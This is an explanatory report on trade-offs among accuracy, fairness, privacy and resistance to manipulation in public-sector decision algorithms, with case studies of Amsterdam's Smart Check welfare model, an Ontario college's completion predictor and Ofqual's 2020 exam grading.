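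Later work has found ways to reduce the disparity. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) describes a method that stops the clipping limit from falling too low, which significantly improved accuracy for the worst-served class. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that, when generating artificial records that imitate real ones, modelling each group separately generally narrowed the gap between groups. Under strong privacy protection, however, it put the smaller group at a disadvantage, because that group had fewer records to outweigh the noise. With one simpler method, privacy protection had no visible effect, probably because the method's other errors were larger.

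### Manipulation

Bosri and colleagues describe two ways to manipulate a model. In *evasion*, someone alters the inputs to get a different result, such as approval for a loan. In *poisoning*, someone tampers with the training data, as a hiring manager might do to favour certain applicants. A common defence against evasion is *adversarial training*. For each training case x with outcome y, the computer searches for the alteration a, up to a size r, that causes the model f the most error. It then adjusts the model to minimise the average of

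max over |a| ≤ r of loss(f(x + a), y)

Protecting a model against manipulation can lower its ordinary accuracy because it has to rely less on informative inputs that people can easily alter. Suppose a model based on the savings that applicants declare classifies 90% of applications correctly, and one based on verified bank records classifies 80% correctly. If everyone is honest, choosing the second model lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, and the loss falls on the extra people it misclassifies. If a share q of applicants misstate their savings and always fool the first model, its accuracy falls to 90% × (1 − q). The second model is more accurate once q is above about 11%.

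Sanderson and colleagues report that adversarial training can raise accuracy when the dataset is small, because it stops the model from fitting quirks of the sample, but is likely to lower accuracy when the dataset is large. It can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups, even when the training data are balanced.

Keeping a rule secret is an easier defence against manipulation, but it conflicts with the demand for explanation. Suppose an agency checks every application with a declared rent above £900. Publishing the rule would let someone inflating a claim avoid the check by declaring £890. It would also help an honest applicant whose rent of £700 was typed in as £7,000 to work out what went wrong and ask for a correction.

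Rudin replies that if people can game a system, its design is probably poor. A borrower who raises a credit score by paying off debt should also become a better risk. That works when improving the input also improves what the agency cares about. A false statement about rent doesn't do this, and checking tenancy agreements would be a better defence against it than secrecy. Sanderson and colleagues advise designers to consider what to disclose and to whom. An agency could let applicants see and correct the data it holds on them without publishing the threshold, although someone who applied repeatedly might still work it out.

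### When one protection weakens another

Bosri and colleagues collected research in which a defence against one problem made others worse.

| Defence against | What it can worsen |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Accuracy, privacy of the training data, gaps between groups |
| Privacy attacks | Accuracy, resistance to manipulation, gaps between groups |
| Unfairness | Accuracy, privacy of the training data, resistance to manipulation |

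The table records that these effects can occur, not how large they are, and the public's preferences among them vary with the setting.

Privacy rules often restrict the personal data needed to test for bias, which is a more basic conflict. In the heart attack survey, the explainable boosting machine had an overall recall of 85%. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could see that recall was 75.4% for women and 89.0% for men only because the survey recorded sex. Removing sex from the model narrowed the gap but didn't close it, because answers about smoking and general health also reflect sex.

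| | Average gap in recall between women and men | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 12.8 points | 32% |
| Sex removed from the model | 4.3 points | 35% |
| Separate thresholds for women and men | 1.3 points | 34% |

Using sex to set the thresholds closed more of the gap and caused fewer false positives than leaving sex out. An agency that never collected data on sex could not have measured the gap. Voluntary collection helps only partly, because many people don't answer, as in the hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues.

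One compromise is for an independent auditor to hold the sensitive data and give the agency only each group's rates. But if the auditor adds noise to protect individuals, those rates are least reliable for the smallest groups, as in the example with 50 applications.

### Which costs apply to public decisions?

Most of the public decisions discussed so far rely on tables of records, and the evidence on explanation comes from such tables. It shows that choosing a good interpretable model over boosted trees sacrifices little or no performance on average. It is less clear whether the newest foundation models would do much better on a government caseload, because success on benchmark datasets may not carry over. It is also well established that bias tests on tables need sensitive data, since nobody can compare groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to them.

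The evidence on privacy is mixed. Noise necessarily distorts small counts more than large ones in any table. But the 20-point fall in accuracy comes from images of digits, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested only images and text. The work on artificial records suggests that the effect on tables depends heavily on the method.

Protection against manipulation has the least certain effect on performance in public decisions, because research on adversarial training has concentrated on images. Someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel slightly, whereas a benefit applicant can misstate rent by hundreds of pounds but can't change a date of birth that the agency verifies. The performance lost in image studies is therefore a poor guide to the loss in a benefit system. To estimate its own loss, an agency would have to specify which fields applicants can alter and by how much, then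 test its model against those changes.

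## Can a system be fair by every measure, and what happened when Amsterdam tried?

An agency that accepts some loss of accuracy for fairness still has to choose which rate to equalise between groups. It usually can't equalise them all, because when two groups have different base rates, equalising some rates makes others differ.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a share p of the N people in a group have errors in their applications. If the model's recall is TPR, it rightly flags p × TPR × N of them. If its precision is PPV, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each right one, so a precision of 60% means two wrong flags for every three right ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people without errors gives the false positive rate:

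FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity to show that fairness measures can conflict. If precision and recall are the same in two groups, p is the only term on the right-hand side that can differ, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, both with 60% precision and 60% recall.

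| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People with errors | 200 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 40 |
| People without errors | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4.4% |

A person without errors is more than twice as likely to be checked in the first group as in the second. The agency could lower the first group's false positive rate to 4.4% at the same precision, but recall in that group would fall from 60% to about 27%. It could also equalise recall and the false positive rate across the groups and let precision differ, as with the two groups of benefit applications in the first section. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates, if the model never flags anyone wrongly, or if it finds no errors at all.

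Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores, which applies before anyone sets a threshold. They asked whether scores could be calibrated in each group and also have the same average in both groups, first among people with the outcome and then among people without it. Call those two averages x and y. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

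y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

If x is 60%, then y is 10% at a base rate of 20% and 4.4% at a base rate of 10%, as in the table. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with x at 100% and y at 0%.

Selecting the same share of each group, known as *statistical parity*, also conflicts with equal error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows that a system can have both only if the base rates are equal or if it selects at random. In one example, a bank chooses which mortgage applications to examine. Among the applicants, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of the 2,000 younger workers repay on time. In each group, the bank picks 30% of the people who repay on time and 30% of those who don't. Its selection rates and error rates are therefore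 equal across the groups, but its choices are no better than random.

Researchers worked out these conflicts after a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica cited its error rates to accuse it of bias against Black defendants. According to Bargh and colleagues' summary, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants (a higher false positive rate), and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often (a lower recall for white defendants). The tool's defenders pointed to its precision, which was similar in both groups. Both sides could be right about the same scores, because a larger share of the Black defendants had a recorded rearrest. Mathematics can't settle whether it matters more that people who don't reoffend face the same risk of a wrong flag in both groups, or that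 a flag is equally likely to be correct in both.

### What Amsterdam set out to build

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. That year it emerged that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the accusations in 2021. Amsterdam's officials thought they had learned from this.

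Amsterdam gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, whose analysis *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's aims. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it did investigate, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. More than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. People who receive too much have to pay it back, and the city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the project's purpose was to prevent such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

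The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that staff can inspect. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. An application with a score above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. One employee there checked whether it deserved an investigation, a second carried out any investigation, and a third, in a different department, made the final decision. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting and visit their homes.

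The training data were a weak point. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, and staff had labelled more than 50% of these cases "investigation-worthy", while in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model was therefore trained on data about people whom somebody already suspected, but it had to screen everyone who applied. This is known as the problem of selective labels. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

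### What the advisers said

Amsterdam's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council is a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others who speak for them. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It called the algorithm "disproportionate", given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

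That last objection has some statistical support. With a base rate of 3%, the model from the first section (80% recall and a 20% false positive rate) would have a precision of only 11%. But Smart Check looked for mistakes as well as fraud, so its base rate would have been higher.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had other objections. He doubted that a city can legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what a particular person will do. He also warned that balancing errors between two broad groups would not protect people who belong to several groups at once, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought the Participation Council would never have agreed, because its members were afraid of another scandal.

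### Which measure did the city choose?

Amsterdam had a procedure for testing bias. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) tells developers to first imagine which groups a system could harm and how, and then choose a fairness measure that fits those harms.

For Smart Check, the city decided to equalise the false positive share, meaning wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group. Officials wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused on the model's efficiency and neglected its overall effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because an agency only has to check the people it flags.

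The false positive share and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. The share equals the rate multiplied by (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate, so if base rates differ, the two measures can't both be equal across groups unless there are no false positives.

The city tried its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the following four measures for this model. The last two rows are calculated from those four.

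| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (statistical parity compares this) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Implied base rate | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| Implied recall | 44.4% | 59.2% |

The often-repeated finding that non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged compares false positive shares. For the same model, the gap among applicants who had done nothing wrong was 70%, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake than a flag on a non-Dutch one.

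The different base rates account for most of the gap in false positive rates. If the model had achieved the same precision and recall for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, their base rate of 59.7% would still have produced a false positive rate of about 43%. Equalising the false positive share would not have removed the gap. With a share of 12% in both groups, the false positive rate would be 23% for Dutch applicants and 30% for non-Dutch applicants.

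The implied base rates may be unreliable, though. They come from judgements by city staff, who may have been quicker to see a problem in a non-Dutch person's file. They are also far higher than the 7% rate at which caseworkers normally flagged people, so they resemble the training data more than an ordinary caseload. Lighthouse Reports does not specify which of the city's datasets the figures describe.

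### Reweighting and the live pilot

The first model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city had taken the unusual step of measuring its caseworkers' errors too, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities.

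To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Suppose that 40 of 100 investigations of Western nationals and 60 of 100 investigations of non-Western nationals had found a problem. A developer can count each Western case with a problem 1.25 times and each one without a problem 0.83 times, and do the reverse for non-Western cases. Problems then appear equally common in both groups, at 50%, so the model gains less from using features correlated with nationality. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions. If the recorded difference came from biased caseworkers, this corrects for that bias, but if the difference was real, the model now underestimates risk for non-Western nationals and overestimates it for Western nationals.

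In the city's tests, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. The city missed this because, as a spokesperson later confirmed, its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. The handbook's list of 20 protected characteristics includes pregnancy and civil status but not parenthood.

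The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023. The pilot on live applications followed that year. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, while the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a public algorithm register, gives April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and the direction of its errors reversed.

| More likely to be wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in tests | Live pilot |
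|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men | Men | Women |

The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people, but the model flagged more, and its flags were about as likely to identify a real problem as caseworkers' referrals had been.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. De Koning and others on the team wanted another 12 months of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in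 person.

Stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whose errors the city had already found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this part of the decision difficult. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

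The city's own public accounts of the project are more favorable. In September 2025, nearly two years after the pilot ended, the register entry listed Smart Check as out of use but still stated that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and assessed applications better than staff could. These were hopes from before the pilot, and its results contradicted them. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, a guide on the city's research platform, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" and mentions that the algorithm was "eventually discontinued", but omits that the council had asked the city to stop.

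### Why did the bias reverse?

The impossibility results explain only part of what went wrong in Amsterdam. They explain why false discovery rates remained unequal after the city had equalised its chosen measure, and why a critic could have found almost any version of the model unfair by some measure, as long as the recorded base rates differed.

The mathematics doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. It rules out perfect equality on every measure at once, but a better model can narrow one gap without widening the others. In the example with base rates of 20% and 10%, raising precision and recall from 60% to 80% in both groups lowers the false positive rate from 10% to 5% in the first group and from 4.4% to 2.2% in the second. This halves the gap in false positive rates while precision and recall stay equal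 across the groups.

The theorem also can't explain the reversal in the pilot, which more likely had practical causes. The theorem doesn't prevent a city from equalising the false positive share alone, and it doesn't predict which group will have the higher share.

One is the threshold. A model trained on data in which half the cases have a problem gives scores that are too high for a caseload where problems are rare. If the base rate falls from 50% to 7% and nothing else changes, the true odds for a person at the threshold of 0.56 are

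(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This is a rough calculation, since 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and nobody knows the true rate. But it fits the rise in investigations, and Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

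Lighthouse treats the reversed bias as a separate and harder puzzle, but a low threshold could also have contributed to it. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply. Among those who made no mistake, 20 Dutch and 30 non-Dutch applicants score above 0.8, and another 80 Dutch and 50 non-Dutch score between 0.56 and 0.8. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive share is 2% for Dutch applicants and 3% for non-Dutch applicants. At 0.56, the shares are 10% and 8%.

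The reweighting may also have overcorrected. If the people who applied in 2023 differed from those in the earlier data, weights that balanced the old cases could have reversed the bias in the new ones. This is a plausible explanation for the reversal by nationality, but a weaker one for the reversal by sex, because the city made no correction for sex. Even so, changing the weights by nationality could have affected women and men differently.

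Staff may also have judged applications differently in the pilot. A false positive was an application that staff decided did not merit an investigation, and that decision had consequences in the pilot but not in the earlier test. The pilot's errors followed the same pattern as the caseworkers' own, which could be a coincidence or could mean that staff judgements affected both.

Chance could also explain the smaller gaps. Suppose half of the 1,600 applications came from women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men. The z statistic used in hiring audits would be 1.3, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. If the model wrongly flagged 30%, the same gap would mean about 264 women and 216 men, and z would be 2.6, which is hard to attribute to chance.

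Nobody will probably ever fully separate these causes. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse wrote tests for the city to run and received only totals. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some of its results for the reweighted model differed from the published ones, though not in substance.

### Corrections to a model that nobody can retrain

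Amsterdam owned its model and could change the training data, but many public bodies buy their systems and can adjust only the outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such adjustments can do for a public college in Ontario, Canada, where a purchased system predicts which new students will fail to complete their programme in the allowed time. Advisers contact the students it flags.

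The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a similar one on the college's data and treated it as closed. They applied six published types of correction and measured the results on 42,138 students who were not in the model's training data. The table compares domestic and international students. Students count as "missed" if they received no flag and did not complete their programmes.

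| Correction | Predictions changed | Missed, domestic | Missed, international | Flagged, domestic | Flagged, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 56% | 24% | 8% |
| Tune one threshold for everyone | 942 | 50% | 56% | 21% | 8% |
| Recalibrate each group separately | 0 | 44% | 56% | 24% | 8% |
| Relabel borderline cases by group | 1,141 | 38% | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| Flip the predictions that look most biased | 76 | 44% | 55% | 24% | 9% |
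| Estimate bias with a second model and correct it | 706 | 44% | 77% | 24% | 4% |
| Force equal flagging rates | 15,485 | 16% | 9% | 53% | 56% |

The earlier corrections either changed little or moved errors from one group to another. Only the last one brought the flagging rates close together, and it did so by flagging over half of all students. In the researchers' example of a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term, and the list would no longer help them decide whom to see first.

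The correction that used a second model did the most harm. It assumed that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one, so it gave international students more favourable predictions. But a favourable prediction here means no flag and therefore no help. The model was already missing more than half of the international students who would not finish, and the correction raised that to 77%. Relabelling borderline cases relied on the same assumption and also widened the gap in flagging rates. When McConvey and colleagues instead defined the disadvantaged group as the one with the most flags, relabelling cut that gap from 16 points to 9, but the share of domestic students it missed rose to 50%. Under that definition, the second-model correction changed nothing. The researchers had written or adapted all six methods, and their versions included the assumption about group size, so these failures are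 stronger evidence of what can go wrong in practice than of flaws in the published methods.

The researchers use *fairness theatre* to mean corrections that improve the figures on an institution's dashboard while leaving the burden of errors on students unchanged or worse. In their clearest example, which compares women and men, the uncorrected model wrongly flagged 3.4% of the women who went on to succeed and 6.9% of the men who did. Flipping selected predictions cut these rates to 0.2% and 0.5%, nearly closing the gap, and a college that tracked only these rates would report a success. But the correction worked by flagging far fewer people, so the share of struggling students the model missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

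None of the methods helped the smallest group much. The college groups non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with missing data as "unknown gender", and the test data included only 42 of them. The model wrongly flagged six of the 18 who completed their programmes and missed seven of the 24 who did not. Relabelling borderline cases reduced the number wrongly flagged to five but raised the number missed to ten.

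## Why do stakeholders reject systems that score well and approve systems that do harm?

People judge a decision system partly on things that performance metrics don't measure, and often without knowing what errors it makes. They may therefore reject a system that scores well, sometimes for sound reasons, or approve one that harms them or others. In Amsterdam, for example, the council of benefit recipients opposed the city's welfare model, and the city's other advisers approved it, before anyone knew how it would perform on live applications.

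### What do people judge that a metric leaves out?

Suppose two benefit agencies use the same model and threshold, and each wrongly flags 1,860 of 10,000 applicants. One tells the people it flags what it needs to check, accepts documents the same day and pays two days later. The other gives no reason and pays after three weeks. Accuracy, recall and precision are identical, but an applicant has good reason to prefer the first agency. Applicants may also object to the purpose of the check, which error rates don't measure.

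Psychologists call the fairness of a decision's procedure, as distinct from its result, *procedural justice*, and being heard is a large part of it. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports an experiment in which students were set work targets. Some could give their views before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who had no say. People evidently value being heard for its own sake, so an agency can win approval by listening to them even if it changes nothing.

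Bosri and colleagues randomly assigned each of 777 people in the United States to one of four scenarios, in which an organisation assesses someone's risk before deciding a prison sentence, a mortgage rate, a job applicant's chances or a health insurance premium. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for an employee to assess the risk, and for an automated system to assess it.

| | Prison | Mortgage | Hiring | Insurance |
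|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a human assessment acceptable | 46% | 73% | 76% | 49% |
| Found an automated assessment acceptable | 33% | 46% | 44% | 48% |
| Chose accuracy over fairness | 80% | 75% | 68% | 78% |
| Chose accuracy over protection from manipulation | 60% | 74% | 72% | 68% |

Participants significantly preferred human assessment in every scenario except insurance. The preference was strong for mortgages and hiring but weak for prison sentences, where fewer than half accepted even a human assessment. Many may have objected to basing a sentence on predicted reoffending, whoever makes the prediction.

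Their written comments mention several things that error rates do not measure. Some said a person could make allowances for a young adult, an immigrant or a gig worker with a short credit history. Others worried that nobody would notice wrong data, or that people could not appeal against a score they did not understand. They saw faults in human decisions too, such as sales quotas, bad moods and a preference for candidates like oneself.

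The wording of the question may have influenced the answers in the bottom half of the table, where most people seem willing to accept bias in exchange for accuracy. To avoid existing stereotypes, the researchers described bias as favouring brunettes. The options ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes and was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody and was highly incorrect. Some participants explained that favouring one group is better than marginalising one, although in hiring, a job that goes to a favoured candidate is lost to someone else. The options were also far apart, whereas in the public programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, reducing the gaps between groups changed precision by at most one percentage point.

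Of the eight trade-offs in the study, only two differed significantly between scenarios, and both were between fairness and similar privacy risks. In one, participants chose between preventing bias and stopping employees from working out whose sensitive records were in the training data. More participants chose fairness in the prison scenario (63%) and in hiring (76%), while more chose privacy for mortgages (60%) and, by a smaller margin, for insurance. But the sensitive information also differed. It was wealth in the prison scenario, a criminal record in hiring, minority status for mortgages and mental health for insurance. Several participants thought an employer ought to know about a criminal record, so the shift may reflect the kind of information as much as the kind of decision.

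The study's participants came from an online panel, and 12% said they worked in machine learning. None of them stood to lose a job or a mortgage, so their answers show which concerns come to mind but are a weak guide to how people would react to a real refusal.

### How did England's exam regulator grade students without exams?

In March 2020, the government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to award GCSEs, which students take at about 16, and A levels, which universities use to select students at 18. According to Education Committee correspondence, Ofqual would have preferred socially distanced exams. It could have refused the minister's direction to calculate grades, but decided that going ahead was in students' best interests.

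Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. For each subject, teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Exam boards then used the school's recent results to predict how many of each grade it should receive, adjusting for differences in earlier attainment between the 2020 students and previous ones. They gave out those grades in rank order. The teachers' estimates had little effect unless the group was small.

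In Ofqual's worked example, 89 students at a school took a subject over three years. Six received the top grade, A*, and four failed. If 30 students with similar earlier attainment took the subject in 2020, the school could expect about two A*s and one fail. The student ranked third would probably miss an A* however good she was, and the student ranked last would probably fail. A ranking can't show whether the last student is slightly or far behind the one above.

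Ofqual had a serious reason for not simply using the teachers' estimates. The estimates would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, and almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were more optimistic than others, so students at cautious schools would have lost out.

### What did the tests show?

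Ofqual tested 11 versions of the method on data from 2019, when students sat exams. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the version it chose gave more than 90% of students a grade within one of their real result, not counting schools with fewer than ten entrants. But a one-grade error can matter a great deal to a student whose university place depends on an exact grade.

The tests also assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly. Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their actual marks. If a school had two As and three Bs and the model predicted exactly that, ranking the students by their marks would give all five the right grade. A teacher who swapped the second and third students would cause two errors that the test could not detect. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2020), the engineer George Constantinides argued that the tests therefore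 overestimated the model's accuracy. He added that a single grade did not convey the uncertainty.

To check for unfairness, Ofqual compared schools with different shares of girls, poorer students and ethnic groups. The strongest effect it reported was small and favoured the group concerned. In GCSE history, the model overestimated the pass rate (grade 4 or above) by 1.6 points where the share of white students on free school meals was ten points higher. But this was an average across schools. If the model marks one student up and another down in the same school, the errors can cancel out in the school's figures even though both students have the wrong grade.

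### What did the consultation find?

In April 2020 Ofqual asked the public about its plans and received 12,623 responses. Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) reports that 89% of those who answered the question agreed with the aims of standardising grades. Support for the proposed rules was lower, and students' views differed sharply from schools'. The table shows the share who agreed with each proposal, calculated from the published counts. The student figures cover those in Year 11 or above, the normal age group for these exams.

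| Proposal | Everyone | Schools and colleges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect teachers' estimated grades and rankings | 82% | 94% | 64% |
| Emphasise schools' past results, as the fairest approach | 54% | 48% | 41% |
| No appeals against teachers' professional judgement | 44% | 70% | 16% |
| No challenges to a student's place in the ranking | 50% | 92% | 15% |
| Appeals only from schools, not from students | 47% | 65% | 14% |

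In May, Ofqual (2020) announced that 82% of the 12,623 respondents supported adopting "the grading process". The 82% comes from the question in the first row, which was about collecting information from schools, and only 11,024 people answered it. The question about using past results had much less support. Among students, 50% opposed using them and 41% supported it.

The overall figures mainly reflect adults' views. Only 943 responses came from students in Year 11 or above, compared with 4,325 from parents and 3,849 from teachers. Respondents chose to take part and described their own roles, and more than 70 sent identical answers about one school. A different mix of respondents could have produced a different majority on the same proposal.

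The written comments were more useful than the percentages. Teachers warned that the poor results of earlier students would hold back students who would have excelled. A university doubted the method could deal with talented students who were outliers in their schools, and several schools said it would penalise them for improving. An exam board thought a gap between teachers' estimates and final grades might cause public criticism. Schools had reasons to oppose appeals, mainly that parents would pressure teachers, but the rules would leave students few ways to correct an error.

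Respondents could not examine the finished model because Ofqual was still choosing it. In July the House of Commons Education Committee called for the model's immediate publication, but Ofqual published no details until A-level results day, 13 August, according to the committee's chair, Robert Halfon (2020). Shortly before results day, Halfon's *The unconscious bias of standardised grades* (2020) reported that only a quarter of school staff believed all students would get a fair deal.

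### Why did the grades have to be withdrawn?

On results day, Ofqual reported that 96.4% of calculated grades were the same as the teacher's estimate or within one grade of it. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020) reports that around 40% of A-level grades were downgraded. Both figures can be right, because most reductions were by a single grade. Students usually take three A levels, so the share with at least one reduction could be well above 40%. It would have been 78% (1 − 0.6³) if reductions had been independent, but it was probably lower because reductions tended to affect the same schools.

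The people most at risk were strong students at schools with weak past results, and students at improving schools. FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco* reports that Ofqual told the prime minister's office about the risks to both groups on 7 August. It also reports that Ofqual's first advice to ministers was that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for every student would be "challenging if not impossible". Students in small groups had an advantage, because their grades depended more on teachers' optimistic estimates.

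Whether poorer students did worse depends on which grades one counts. Schools Week reports that Ofqual's figures showed a larger reduction in grades A* to C for poorer students. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) states that the adjustments were similar overall. Better-off students had the larger reductions at A and A*, and poorer students had the larger reductions at lower grades, so an average over all grades hides the difference.

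The government abandoned the calculated grades four days after results day. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* explains that students received the teacher's estimate wherever it was higher than the calculated grade. Ofqual apologised to MPs but still called the approach "sound in principle". It said that students with reasonable expectations would not accept a lower grade based on teachers' rankings and statistical predictions. Camden reports in *Ofqual fundamental mistake to believe algorithm grades would ever be acceptable* that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, thought the mistake was to believe the public would ever accept such grades.

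The students had also identified a real fault, so the failure was not only one of public opinion. Most students who answered the consultation in April had opposed the limits on appeals. In December, Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) concluded that an appeal process after results was essential for students whose grades the model might have got wrong, because it would allow more evidence to be considered.

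### Why do people approve of harmful systems?

People also tend to think a procedure is fairer when it favours them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an online experiment in which participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than that of telling them the algorithm was very biased against some demographic groups.

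This *outcome favourability* can distort a satisfaction survey. Suppose 90% of the applicants the benefit agency's model does not flag call the system fair, compared with 30% of those it flags. If the model flags 2,420 of 10,000 applicants, overall approval is 75%. If the agency raised its threshold and flagged only 1,000, approval would rise to 84%, even if the model then missed most of the errors it was meant to find.

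Favourable outcomes may also have helped to end the exam dispute. No student's grade fell when the calculated grades were withdrawn, and many rose. But the change restored the differences between optimistic and cautious schools that Ofqual had tried to remove. It also meant that the next year's students would compete for some of the same opportunities against people with more generous grades.

An explanation can increase trust even when it contains no information. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment in which an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if the reason was being in a rush, and 93% if the reason was only having to make copies. With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they were given the empty reason or none. People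 seem to examine a reason more carefully when agreeing is more inconvenient.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had thirty people use an app that recommended meals. Those who saw an empty explanation reported about as much trust as those who saw a real one. Each group had roughly ten people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and people may judge a meal recommendation differently from a decision on a benefit claim. The result is still a reason not to treat higher trust as proof that an explanation works. A better test is whether people who read the explanation can find a mistake in their own case.

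Mistaken beliefs about automation can also lead people to approve harmful systems. Some of the people Bosri and colleagues surveyed thought an automated system would treat everyone equally because it has no emotions or prejudice. But a model without emotions or prejudice can still repeat the bias in the records it was trained on.

### Who gets asked?

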